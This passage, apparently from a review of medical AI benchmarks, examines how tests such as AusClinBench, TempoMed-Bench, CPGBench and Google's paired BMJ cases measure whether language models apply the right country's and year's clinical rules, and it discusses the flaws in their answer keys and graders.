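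GPT-4o turned these entries into multiple-choice questions, which the first author checked. Each question describes a patient in a named country and asks which "commonly used" traditional plant is "most appropriate" for treatment. The options are two plants and two Western medicines, and the correct answer is always one of the plants.

Five medical language models chose the right plant 25–39% of the time when they saw only the four options, and 48–52% of the time when they also saw the question. The question makes guessing easier because it asks for a plant, which rules out two options. Among the answers that named a plant, only about 50–58% named the right one, and guessing would give 50%. The models seem to have understood what kind of answer was wanted without knowing much about the remedies. Two of the models have identical results on the full question, to the decimal, so one row of the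 results may be a copying error.

In a second task, three smaller models completed a sentence about a patient, and Nimo and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to a plant and a Western medicine. Without examples in the prompt, the models gave the Western medicine the higher probability in roughly 73–80% of cases, a share that Nimo and colleagues call a cultural bias score. Adding examples lowered the score by about 5–20 percentage points for most models, while instructing one model to take on a role pushed its score very high.

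The preference is a bias only if the two treatments work equally well. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in every scenario and that their dataset has no patient outcomes. One entry lists bitter leaf for fever and malaria in Uganda. Malaria can kill, so a model that chooses a proven drug over bitter leaf may be giving a better answer than the one in the key.

"Commonly used" and "most appropriate" are different claims. A survey can show which plants people in Uganda use for malaria. Whether bitter leaf cures malaria has to be tested in trials, and the answer is the same in every country. What the Ugandan health ministry tells doctors to prescribe is a third question. A benchmark can include all three separately, and a good model should be able to recognise the remedy a patient mentions without endorsing it. The survey question may also need to specify a community rather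 than a country, since herbal practice in Nigeria differs between Yoruba and Hausa communities.

### Why an answer key needs a date

The correct answer can change over time even when the place and the authority stay the same. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, from successive editions of medical guidelines. They began with about 23,000 articles and used a language model to link each guideline to earlier ones by the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 series. They then used a model to find recommendations that had changed and a second model to check them, which left 721 changes. Each change became a multiple-choice question with five options: the new recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

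One question asks whether a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver is obese. She isn't under the 2022 Korean guideline, which sets the threshold at 25. The answer key counts her as obese under the 2024 edition because of her waist size and her other illnesses, but that is debatable. The 2024 text calls for a waist or body fat measurement "in addition to BMI", and only people with confirmed obesity go on to the step that disregards BMI. An expert should check a key like this before anyone relies on it, even if it names the right guideline and year.

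GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, chose the current recommendation about 71% of the time and the outdated one 15–17% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question so that the older recommendation became correct, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its earlier level.

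Part of this drop may come from how the questions are written. In one published example, the current recommendation is by far the longest option and lists the most safeguards, so a model could choose it without having learned either edition. But another test also suggests that models are bad at dating changes in advice. Guan and colleagues asked models whether an old and a new recommendation held in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time in 3.6% of cases, apparently two out of 55.

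Search helped unevenly. With one set of search tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 38% to 52% on older editions and from 80% to 85% on current ones. With another set, its accuracy on current editions fell to 77%. In one failure, the model found the right guideline along with other documents but still answered incorrectly.

A builder should therefore put the date in the question and record where the answer came from. For each question, Epstein stores the source's address, the date of access, the sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program later reopens the source to check that the sentence is still there. This check can miss a new edition if the old one stays online. One answer, on acute rheumatic fever, did not match the current guideline until Epstein corrected it. Bergamaschi and colleagues test for outdated knowledge by comparing BMJ Best Practice editions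 from December 2025 and September 2026.

Sometimes a question needs to give the exact day, not just the year. This is true of questions about US federal vaccine advice while a court case over the vaccine panel's membership is open. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that on 6 October 2026 an appeals court heard arguments over a ruling that had blocked the health secretary's appointees to the panel.

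### Matching the authority to the question

| What the question asks | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|
| Is this legal, or is it a professional duty? | The statute or regulator's rule in force on the stated date |
| Will a public scheme or an insurer pay? | The subsidy schedule or coverage rules |
| What care do official recommendations support? | A named guideline and edition that applies where the patient is |
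| What does this hospital do? | The hospital's protocol, supplied with the question |
| Does the treatment work? | Trials or other outcome data, with the date of the evidence |
| What do people here commonly use? | A survey of the community in question |
| What should the doctor do for this patient? | Several local specialists, who judge whether any departure from the guideline is justified |

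## Testing knowledge of one country's current rules

The simplest test of local knowledge covers only one country's current rules. It can't show how a model handles two conflicting standards, but a model that doesn't know the Australian rule has little chance of choosing it over the American one. AusClinBench, the benchmark of Australian rules, is a useful example, partly because its author, the general practitioner Daniel Epstein, reports the benchmark's mistakes in detail.

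### What AusClinBench asks

The October 2026 release has 142 questions in five areas. Each question describes a short scenario and has one answer, which Epstein stored with its source and effective date.

| Area | Questions | What they test | Correct without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare billing | 52 | Which fees a doctor may claim, and in what combination | 64.8% |
| Immunisation and screening | 33 | Ages, intervals and funded groups | 87.6% |
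| Subsidised medicines | 24 | Conditions for prescribing at the subsidised price | 56.0% |
| Urgent warning signs | 20 | When to refer a patient urgently, and first aid | 79.3% |
| Professional duties | 13 | Legal obligations of doctors and clinics | 77.7% |

The last column shows the pooled answers of 28 AI models that were given only the question. It excludes five immunisation questions on which the guideline states no position.

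One published question is about a clinic that wants to put three genuine Google reviews on its website, all praising a named doctor. The model has to determine whether this advertising is legal and what the maximum penalty is for an individual. The correct answer is that it's illegal, with a maximum penalty of 60,000 Australian dollars. The model fills in a form with one field for each part, and a program, rather than an LLM judge, marks the answer correct only if both fields match the key exactly.

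The form also lets a model decline to answer. Every response is therefore correct, declined, or a "confident error", which is a wrong answer given without declining. Epstein treats the rate of confident errors as the main measure of safety. Software can pass a declined question to a person, but a confident error gives nobody a reason to check it.

The instructions tell every model to answer "strictly as the Australian rules stand", so ambiguity about the country can't explain an answer that gives an American rule. They don't include a date, though, so the model has to answer as if the question is about the present.

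Only 30 of the questions are public. Epstein keeps the other 112 private because developers might otherwise train new models on them, and the scores would then partly measure memory of the test. This protection is incomplete, because in October he tested the last three models on all the questions through a subscription service where he couldn't switch off data collection.

### Separating recall failures from reasoning failures

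Each model answers every question twice, first with only the question and then with the governing clause (the passage of the rule that the correct answer came from) added to the prompt. Each pair of answers has four possible outcomes.

| Question alone | With the clause | Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | 2,607 (76.7%) |
| Wrong | Right | Recall failure | 684 (20.1%) |
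| Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning failure | 81 (2.4%) |
| Right | Wrong | Distracted | 26 (0.8%) |

These counts exclude pairs in which the model declined the first time. They also exclude the five immunisation questions without a settled answer, and ten questions about facts such as billing item numbers, for which any useful clause would state the answer.

Of the 791 failed pairs, 684 (86%) were recall failures. Anyone building a medical product could fix a recall failure by supplying the right rule, but this would not fix a reasoning failure. Every model got at least 90% of the paired questions right when the prompt included the exact clause.

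The clause sometimes makes the question too easy. Only 12 of the 28 models answered the advertising question correctly without the clause, and all 28 did with it. That clause states the $60,000 penalty, so the second attempt was largely a reading test. Epstein found 37 questions where the clause contains a number or phrase from the answer key that the question doesn't. Recall failures made up 92% of the failed pairs on those questions and 81% on the rest, so the finding mostly holds without them. He didn't measure how often a clause reveals a yes-or-no answer.

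Exact matching also rejected correct answers because of their formatting. In an earlier release, the program marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key contained an underscore, and it rejected number ranges with the wrong kind of dash. Epstein reran the affected questions after replacing their free-text fields with lists of options. On the nine questions he changed last, reasoning failures fell from 107 to 16. Some of that drop may have come from the lists, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

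The remaining reasoning failures are hard to interpret as a group. When one model took the July test twice under identical conditions, 2.8% of its answers changed, more than the whole share of reasoning failures. One question does look like a failure of reasoning. Its clause includes the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models were given this text and still answered that no exception applied.

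### Accuracy and confident errors

Accuracy without the clause ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Among the 25 models that ran under the same conditions, the five best scored between 82.2% and 92.7%, but their order means little because there were too few questions to show a statistically significant difference between any two of them.

Confident errors made up 6.6% to 47.8% of answers, depending on the model. Most models rarely declined to answer, so ranking them by confident errors mostly reverses the accuracy ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5, an exception, got only 54.7% of the questions right but declined 20.4%, so it made fewer confident errors than ten more accurate models. A clinic that sends declined questions to its staff might prefer such a model. But Haiku was one of the three October models, which ran with different settings, and nobody checked whether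 it declined the right questions.

The five immunisation questions without a settled answer tested whether models can recognise that no rule exists. The guideline gives no directive on these points, so the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. In 115 of 140 answers (82%), the model gave a directive anyway. Epstein also paired each of these questions with a similar one that does have a settled answer, so that a model couldn't do well by declining to give a directive every time. Models answered both questions correctly in only 23 of 140 pairs. Five questions are too few to rank the models, but overall the models clearly tended to invent directives.

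### Which rules the wrong answers followed

A recall failure shows that the model didn't produce the current rule, but not where its wrong answer came from. To find out, Epstein searched primary sources for the rules behind the 571 wrong answers that ten models had given in July. He could classify 153 of the 571. Of those 153, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave a foreign rule, and 12% gave a fabricated one.

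At least 18% of the 571 wrong answers followed a superseded rule, and at least 6% followed a foreign one. The two-thirds share of outdated rules among the classified answers can't be extended to all the wrong answers. Researchers can find a document containing an old rule, but no such document exists for an invented number, so fabricated rules may well be more common among the unclassified answers.

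*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a roughly similar figure for outdated advice. It collected 96 failures by AI models on questions written from a patient's point of view, and attributed 13 of them (13.5%) to outdated guidelines or treatment recommendations. The most common type of failure, with 17 cases, was getting the choice or dose of a medicine wrong.

If models mostly lack the current rule, letting them look it up should help, and in July it did. With web search and no clause, all ten models improved, reaching between 84% and 95%. They also improved on the questions Epstein had designed so that the easiest answer to find online was a superseded or foreign rule, although Epstein had predicted before the run that search would make them worse on those.

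Bergamaschi and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from search. On questions about recently revised recommendations, seven models followed the new advice an average of 70.9% of the time without help. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, while putting the revised guideline in the prompt added 15. When the prompt contained the superseded edition instead, every model scored well below what it had achieved without help. AusClinBench did not test this situation. It always supplied the clause that the answer key came from, so its results apply to a product that always retrieves the right document.

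### When the rule depends on the patient

Many Australian rules on funding, vaccination and treatment are different for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, so naming the country is not always enough to determine the answer. Twenty of the AusClinBench questions test this.

The models got 79.5% of these 20 questions right, compared with 69.8% of the others, but the 20 are mostly in the easier areas. When questions within the same area are compared, the advantage shrinks to 4.7 points, and the margin of error is wide enough that the models may actually have done worse on these questions.

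Some of the errors behind this average are serious, however. One question concerns a vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults that had recently changed. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. Another asks for the antibiotic dose for a middle ear infection in an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander child. Eight models gave the dose from another country's guidance, despite instructions to use Australian rules. With the clause in the prompt, all 28 models answered the vaccine question correctly, and 27 did so for the antibiotic question.

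Four questions ask for two rules, one for a non-Indigenous patient and one for an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient. Of 112 answers, 13 were wrong about the Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient and six were wrong about the non-Indigenous patient. In six of the 13, the model applied the rule for the general population. The difference between 13 and six could be due to chance, so these cases illustrate a kind of error without showing how common it is. A benchmark builder should still record which group of patients a rule covers, along with the place and date.

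### The rheumatic fever question

The answer key was wrong for one of the 20 questions, which is about acute rheumatic fever. This illness can follow a throat infection and damage the heart, and patients take antibiotics for years afterwards to prevent another attack. The question asks for the minimum length of this treatment for an Aboriginal teenager who has had one attack and has no heart disease.

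Epstein had taken the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review article. The current Australian rule is at least five years after the last attack or until age 21, whichever is longer, according to the table in RHDAustralia's *Recommended duration of secondary prophylaxis*. Someone whose attack came at 14 can therefore stop treatment at 21, but would have continued until 24 under the older ten-year minimum.

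The benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule and eight right for giving the 2017 rule. The automatic check on sources didn't catch the mistake, because the 2017 article still contained the quoted sentence. Epstein noticed it while analysing the questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. He had earlier labelled six of the correct answers as a foreign rule when classifying the July answers that were marked wrong.

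A text search of the current guideline might not have caught it either, because RHDAustralia still lists ten years or until age 21, but for patients who have mild heart disease after rheumatic fever. Recording only the guideline's year may not be precise enough, because the version history in RHDAustralia's *The 2020 Australian guideline for prevention, diagnosis and management* (2020) lists a first version in February 2020 and a change to the length of treatment for "selected groups" that September. Storing the version number is safer.

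A mistake like this can also inflate the number of recall failures. The clause for this question came from the same 2017 article as the answer key. A model that gave the current rule on its own and then followed the outdated clause would have been marked wrong the first time and right the second, as if the clause had supplied missing knowledge. Epstein corrected the key, rescored the first answers, and removed the second answers from the results.

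Agreement among models can suggest that the answer key is wrong, but it can't establish which answer is right. On one billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Correcting one question moved each model's score by only 0.7 points, but it mattered more for the benchmark's main question of whether the best model meets a set standard. Before testing any models, Epstein had decided to compare the standard with the whole margin of error around the best score. Models would fail if the margin lay entirely below the standard and pass if it lay entirely above.

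He first set the standard at 90%. On 7 September 2026, after seeing results, he raised it to 95%, arguing that one error in ten is too many when a rule decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, with a margin of error from 87.1% to 96.0%. That range includes both 90% and 95%, so the result is undecided under either standard.

Changing a standard after seeing results is still bad practice, and here the higher standard made a verdict of failure more likely. Epstein discloses that such a verdict would have kept the project going, and that he runs a consultancy that could benefit from attention to the benchmark. The actual verdict could also easily change, because the best model would fail the 95% standard if two of its correct answers turned out to rest on wrong answer keys. At its current score, about 350 questions would be needed to show that it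 falls short.

All the answer keys are one doctor's reading of the sources. Two other general practitioners are due to review them but haven't yet. No clinicians have taken the test, so nobody knows whether 56% on subsidised medicines is better or worse than a typical doctor would manage from memory. Doctors seldom need to remember these details because, in Epstein's experience, prescribing software supplies most of them. The questions also favour precise rules that are easy to get wrong, and more than a third are about billing. A score of 92.7% therefore doesn't measure a model's command of everything an Australian doctor needs to know.

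### Guidelines from many countries

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* describes CPGBench, a much larger benchmark that covers nine countries or regions and two international bodies. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. For each recommendation, another model wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives that advice to a patient.

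CPGBench uses these conversations in two tasks. In the detection task, the tested model reads the whole conversation, lists the guideline recommendations in it, and names the guideline each one comes from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the recommendation, and the model writes the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o then judges whether the reply reflects that recommendation.

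The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1–89.6% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 3.6–29.7%. Adherence ranged from 21.8% to 63.2%, with GPT-5 scoring highest.

The gap between detection and adherence is not very surprising. In the detection task, the recommendation is already in the text, so a model can find it without having known it before. In the adherence task, the model must produce the recommendation itself at a particular point in the conversation. A reply that asks another question first and omits the recommendation scores zero, even though a doctor might reasonably do the same. The judge can also be lenient. It gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning only "immunotherapy" when a British guideline recommended tebentafusp, a cancer drug of that type.

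In every region, every model detected more than half of the recommendations, but adherence was lower than detection. Most models were best at naming guidelines from the UK, the US and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 led in most regions, but on guidelines from mainland China the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3 matched or beat it. Four models couldn't correctly name any guidelines from a small European society for digestive disorders. No model named more than 60% of the guidelines from any source.

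These differences could reflect how much of each country's guidance was in the training data, but they could also come from the mix of subjects. For example, preventive medicine makes up 45% of the World Health Organization's recommendations and has the highest overall adherence of any specialty. The regions are also unevenly represented, with Canada, the UK and Germany together supplying 63% of the recommendations and Hong Kong less than 1%.

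In CPGBench, 56 clinicians reviewed a sample of the conversations and found almost all of them suitable. But all 56 were licensed in China and read the conversations in Chinese translation. They were asked to judge the clinical logic, not whether the advice fitted local culture, so their review doesn't show whether the German conversations, for example, matched German practice.

### Why many countries don't make a test of conflicts

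CPGBench builds each conversation around one recommendation. If it included both the American and the English thresholds for high blood pressure, each would appear in a separate conversation with a different patient. A model that applies the American threshold to everyone would get one right and one wrong. The wrong answer would score zero, the same as a reply that never mentions blood pressure, so nobody could tell from the scores that the model had used a foreign rule.

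Much medical advice is also the same everywhere, so a model can score well on a country's guidelines without knowing anything specific to that country. Similarly, GPT-4o followed some recommendations published after its release. The researchers examined 20 of these cases to find out why. In some, the new guideline repeated older advice, such as a yearly flu vaccine for everyone aged six months or over. In others, ordinary tact was enough, as with a recommendation to encourage reluctant people to seek help for gambling.

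To test a conflict between countries' recommendations, a benchmark needs paired cases in which the recommendations differ. Epstein traced some wrong answers to the rules behind them, so even without such pairs, 142 well-chosen questions about one country can reveal more about foreign rules than 32,155 recommendations from many countries.

### National medical exams

National exams are a convenient source of local questions because an official body has already written the questions and answers. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) combines ten Japanese licensing exams, for professions from medicine to midwifery. Exams also have a pass mark, which allows some comparison with people, though passing can be a low standard. Poland's final medical exam requires only 56% to pass, but most candidates aim for about 90% because their rank determines their specialist training, according to *Reassessing High-Performing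 LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026).

*WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 568 medical exam questions with images from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, both in the original language and in English. GPT-4o scored 88% on the Japanese questions in Japanese but 58% on the Israeli ones in Hebrew. Translating the Israeli questions into English raised its score only to 63%, so language explains part of the gap. The rest might come from Israeli medical practice or from a harder exam. The translations keep the original answers, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of language, not of national rules. Matos and colleagues also left out questions with more than one correct option and acknowledge that this may not reflect real medicine.

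Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set, *PeruMedQA*, of 8,380 questions from exams that Peruvian doctors took between 2018 and 2025 to enter specialist training. They tested ten medical models, and the best, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored as high as 89% in psychiatry. They also trained a much smaller model on the exams from before 2025, and report that it beat the 27-billion-parameter model on three exams, from 2019, 2022 and 2023. The small model had already seen most of those questions in training, so only its results on the 2025 exams are a fair test.

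General medical training may not help a model on a national exam. On Spain's exam for specialist training, a medical version of Google's Gemma model did worse than the ordinary version in 13 of 18 specialties, according to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026).

The main weakness of exam sets is that researchers usually assume the official answers are correct. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues checked that their software had copied the answers correctly, and fixed 16 errors, but didn't check whether the answers were right. A 2018 answer may follow a rule that has since been replaced, as the 2017 answer on rheumatic fever does.

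All the models failed the same 190 Peruvian questions. These made up about 2.5% of the 2018 questions and 2.9% of the 2025 questions, which suggests that outdated answers were not the main cause, since the share should then be higher in older exams. To find out why the models failed, a Peruvian specialist would have to check the 190 questions against current national guidance.

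## Building paired medical cases from regional guidelines

Paired cases can reveal when a model applies one country's rules everywhere. In November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, described building 731 such pairs from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. They compared its US and International editions on 82 topics where regional recommendations differ.

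The Dutch and US cancer guidelines seldom define groups of patients in the same way. The two BMJ editions avoid this problem because they come from one publisher and cover the same topics in the same format, which makes it much easier to see where their advice differs.

### From two editions to one patient

Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash did this work in three stages. It began by reading both editions of a topic and listing the differences that would change a patient's care, such as those in first-line drugs, maximum doses, treatment thresholds or reasons to operate. Its instructions excluded differences in wording, spelling, units and drug names (paracetamol and acetaminophen, for example, are the same drug). For each difference, the model copied the relevant sentences from both editions and recorded which countries the International advice applied to and which authorities it came from.

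In the second stage, the model checked each difference against the full text of both editions. It rejected a difference if another passage showed that the editions agreed, or if both editions offered both options equally. It also rejected any difference that wouldn't change what a clinician does, such as which test they order or which drug they prescribe. It then rated each difference from 1 to 5 for clinical impact and clarity, and kept only those rated 4 or 5.

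This check compares the editions only with each other. No step compares them with the national guidelines that BMJ's editors were summarising, so an editor's mistake would end up in the answer key.

In the last stage, the model wrote a description of one patient and two matching settings, for example a clinic in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. The prompt asked for a patient for whom the two editions give different advice, perhaps because a risk score falls between their thresholds. Each version has its own answer key, which covers the patient's care as a whole and lists the other edition's advice as something to avoid. The key therefore identifies the foreign rule before any model answers, whereas in AusClinBench, Epstein had to search for the rules behind wrong answers afterwards.

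The 82 topics produced about nine pairs each. Pairs from the same topic may test closely related rules, so the 731 pairs provide less evidence than 731 independent pairs would. The published margins of error don't account for this, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

### A patient with diabetes in two countries

One pair is about a 46-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes but is otherwise at low risk of heart disease. QRISK3, a British risk calculator, estimates her chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years at 4.5%. Should her doctor start her on a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol?

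| | In the United States | In England |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Statin for adults aged 40–75 with diabetes, whatever their calculated risk | Offer a statin if the QRISK3 score is 10% or more |
| Correct plan | Start a moderate-intensity statin | Don't start a statin routinely |
| Answer that follows the foreign rule | No statin, because her risk is below 10% | Start a statin, because she is 46 and has diabetes |

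Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models often default to American thresholds in international cases. A typical wrong answer would therefore be to start the English patient on a moderate-intensity statin because of her age and diabetes. The same plan is correct for the American patient, so a model that gives it in both cases has probably applied the American rule to both.

The American answer agrees with the current US cholesterol guideline. As summarized in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), the guideline recommends a moderate-intensity statin for adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes and no diagnosed artery disease, to bring LDL ("bad") cholesterol below 100 mg/dL. Commentators quoted by ACC (2026) want future editions to recommend more intensive treatment for some patients with high-risk diabetes. This change wouldn't affect the answer for this woman, but it could for a sicker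 patient.

The English answer is less clear-cut. NICE tells doctors to offer atorvastatin 20 mg when the score is 10% or more, but not to rule it out just because the score is lower if the patient has an informed preference for a statin or the score may underestimate the risk. A good English plan would have the doctor discuss the woman's risk and lifestyle with her and keep a statin as an option if she wanted one. If the answer key is just "no statin", a strict grader might fail a plan that an English doctor could easily defend.

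A builder could prevent this by adding that the woman has no strong view about statins and that nothing suggests the score is too low. The case should also say whether she could become pregnant, because NICE lists pregnancy as a reason not to take statins. Otherwise, a model might withhold the drug for a reason unrelated to the country.

### How the grader works

Each model writes a free-text plan, and an LLM judge, again Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores it from 1 to 4 against the answer key.

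| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Follows the recommendation, or makes another clinically appropriate choice | Choosing an equivalent drug from the same class |
| 3 | Minor deviation: not the best plan, but safe | Leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate deviation: a significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | Leaving out the first-line treatment |
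| 1 | Major deviation | Prescribing an unsafe dose or missing an emergency |

A plan counts as a success only if it scores 4, and the main result is the share of plans that do. For the paired cases, the judge also receives a description of the difference each case tests and a checklist for it.

To check the judge, nine primary care doctors reviewed AI-written plans for 200 cases, all from the US editions, with one doctor per case. Each doctor saw the answer key and the judge's initial score, then confirmed or corrected that score. The team then revised the judge's instructions to fit the doctors' scores. With the revised instructions, the judge gave the same score as the doctor for 178 of the 200 plans (89%) and came within one point for 96%.

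The 89% agreement is less impressive given that the doctors gave 158 of the 200 plans a 4, so a judge that gave every plan a 4 would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Of the 42 plans that the doctors marked down, the judge gave 13 a 4. The doctors may also have been reluctant to overrule a score they had already seen, and the team measured agreement on the same plans it had used to revise the instructions. The judge was consistent, however, giving the same score 98.5% of the time when it graded the same plans again. Making the plans more than twice as long without changing their content altered only 4% of the scores.

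The check also didn't cover the paired cases, where the judge has a harder task. It gives a 4 to any "alternative but clinically appropriate choice", and another country's first-line treatment can easily look like one. Under its general instructions, the judge also shouldn't penalise a plan for starting preventive heart medicines before test results are back, as long as the plan orders the right tests. But for the English patient with diabetes, starting such a medicine is the error that the case is meant to detect.

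The extra checklist should override these instructions, but Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge still needs independent validation on the regional cases. If the judge sometimes accepts a foreign rule as a reasonable alternative, the models make more of these errors than their scores reflect.

### Results when the prompt names the country

The team tested seven Gemini models, from the small 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.8 Flash, and ran each five times on every case. Every prompt named the country where the patient was. All seven models did better on the US versions, by an average of 11.1 percentage points.

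| Average of seven models | US versions | International versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named, no other help | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Country named, with web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |

The percentages in the table are calculated from the differences between conditions and the other averages that Bergamaschi and colleagues report. Even 69.2% is low for these models, which averaged about 77% without help on 3,200 ordinary cases from the US editions. The paired cases are probably harder because they focus on points where official advice differs.

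No doctors attempted the paired cases, so it isn't clear whether a British doctor would do better than 58.1%. On the 200 US cases, the nine primary care doctors working without AI scored a 4 only 50.5% of the time. More than half of those cases needed hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write short plans, which lose marks for omissions.

Missing knowledge may not explain all of the 11.1-point gap, since a 5.4-point gap remained when the prompt included the matching edition. The International versions may be somewhat harder in themselves or have stricter answer keys.

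The averages also don't show how often a model got both halves of a pair right, which is the main thing paired cases can reveal. With success rates of 69.2% and 58.1%, the models could have got both halves right in anywhere from 27% to 58% of the pairs. At 27%, they would often have known one country's rule but not the other's. At 58%, they would have known the American rule whenever they knew the International one.

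Web search raised the International score by 4.2 points but barely changed the US score, which fell by 0.4. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that search helps less with American medicine because the models' existing knowledge of it is better. This would also explain why search added only 0.8 points on the ordinary cases, which all come from US editions.

The model wrote all its search queries at once, received the top two Google results for each, and then had to answer without searching again, even if the results were American or out of date. An agent that can check a page's country and date and then keep looking might do better, so 4.2 points shouldn't be treated as the most that search can achieve. Search helped more on AusClinBench, though those questions have short answers that an official Australian page often states outright.

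### British vocabulary with American criteria

Bergamaschi and colleagues noticed that a model's plans for International cases could include British details, such as NHS pathways, a 999 ambulance transfer or Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid), but still apply diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. For the woman with diabetes, such a plan might arrange follow-up with her NHS practice and then prescribe the statin that only the American rule calls for.

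In such cases the model clearly takes the country into account, but only in the wording of the plan, not in the decision. One possible reason is that British web pages often mention 999, while relatively few state the risk score at which a particular treatment should start, so a model could learn the vocabulary long before the thresholds. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe the pattern but don't count how often it occurred, so it could account for much of the gap or only a little.

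This makes local vocabulary a poor sign that a plan follows local rules. A reviewer who skims a plan and sees "999" and "paracetamol" may assume the rest is British too. Some grading criteria have the same weakness. For example, a model could meet the Japanese criterion about the ambulance number while getting the treatment wrong. The BMJ pairs are better in this respect because the first stage excludes differences in drug names and units, so a model can't do well on them just by translating American advice into British English.

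### What "International" means

No doctor practises under an "International" standard. The US edition is fairly close to a national standard, and BMJ describes its US content as based on US clinical guidelines and practice standards. The International edition combines guidelines from the US, the UK, Europe, Oceania and elsewhere, although some topics rely mainly on UK and European ones.

Diabetes on the Net compares statin advice for people with type 2 diabetes. The American guideline recommends statins for everyone aged 40 to 75, NICE recommends them from a ten-year risk of 10%, and the European cardiology societies recommend lowering LDL cholesterol in patients at high or very high risk. A doctor in Munich following the European advice would need to know the risk category of the woman in the statin case, and her QRISK3 score alone may not determine it. If the International version placed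 her in Munich and kept the English answer key, the key might be wrong.

The pipeline offers some protection because it records the countries where each International recommendation applies. Someone building cases could use that record to place every patient in a country whose own authority issued the rule. But the published results combine all the International cases into one score, so they can't show whether the models do worse on British rules than on, say, Australian ones.

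Even when the answer is for the right country, it comes from BMJ's editors and not directly from a national body. BMJ Best Practice says that at least two outside experts review each new topic and that pharmacists check drug alerts from US, European and British regulators every day. This process may well produce good medical advice, but if that advice differs from NICE's, a question about what English guidance recommends should have NICE's answer.

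The mixture of sources can also hide differences between countries. Suppose NICE and the US guideline disagree, and the International and US editions each present both options. The second stage would then discard the difference, even though doctors in Leeds and Ohio would still have different guidelines to follow. The 731 pairs may therefore leave out some of the conflicts that matter most to a particular country.

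The 11.1-point gap is good evidence that these models follow American guidance more closely than a mostly British and European alternative. It doesn't measure their knowledge of any one country's rules. It is also weak evidence about their performance in poorer countries, because both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems. Evaluating a model for a clinic without the recommended scanner or drug would require a different answer key.

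Evaluators could also build pairs from the national guidelines themselves. An earlier Google study of AMIE, a medical AI system, based its 100 patient scenarios on NICE guidance and BMJ Best Practice, and gave doctors and the system access to 527 NICE guidelines, according to *BMJ Best Practice*, a BMJ Group article about the publisher's role in clinical AI. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* collected original documents from bodies such as the Japan Diabetes Society and the Taiwan Society of Cardiology. Evaluators could match these with American guidelines on the same diseases. This would take more work because the documents don't share a format, but each answer would reflect a real jurisdiction's guidelines.

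### Gemini at every stage

Gemini 3.8 Flash found the differences between the regional guidelines, checked them, wrote the cases and graded the answers, and it was also one of the seven models tested. Each of these roles could affect the results differently. No specialist wrote or reviewed the individual cases.

If Gemini overlooks a subtle difference between two editions, no case will test it. Gemini models may get those same differences wrong when they treat a patient, so the finished test could be too easy for them. Gemini could also misread an edition in the first stage and repeat the mistake in the second. Requiring exact quotations makes invented differences less likely, but a quotation can be accurate and still not apply to the patient in the case.

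A judge that favours answers from its own model family would probably raise the US and International scores by similar amounts, which would distort the scores more than the gap between them. But if the judge shared the models' bias towards American practice, it might accept American answers in International cases and make the gap look smaller than it is.

Another limitation is that all seven models are from Google's Flash and Flash Lite ranges, so the size of the gap may be different for larger models or those of other companies. The basic error probably isn't unique to Gemini, though, because foreign rules also appeared among the wrong answers on AusClinBench, which tested models from several companies.

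Outsiders can't check the 731 pairs because BMJ's licence doesn't allow Google to release them. But Bergamaschi and colleagues published condensed versions of their prompts, so another team with access to the two editions could build a similar set. The most useful addition would be to have doctors from each country review a random sample of pairs, answering each case before seeing the key. If British doctors often disagreed with the International answers, part of the gap would come from the test rather than the models.

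### The same method for revised guidelines

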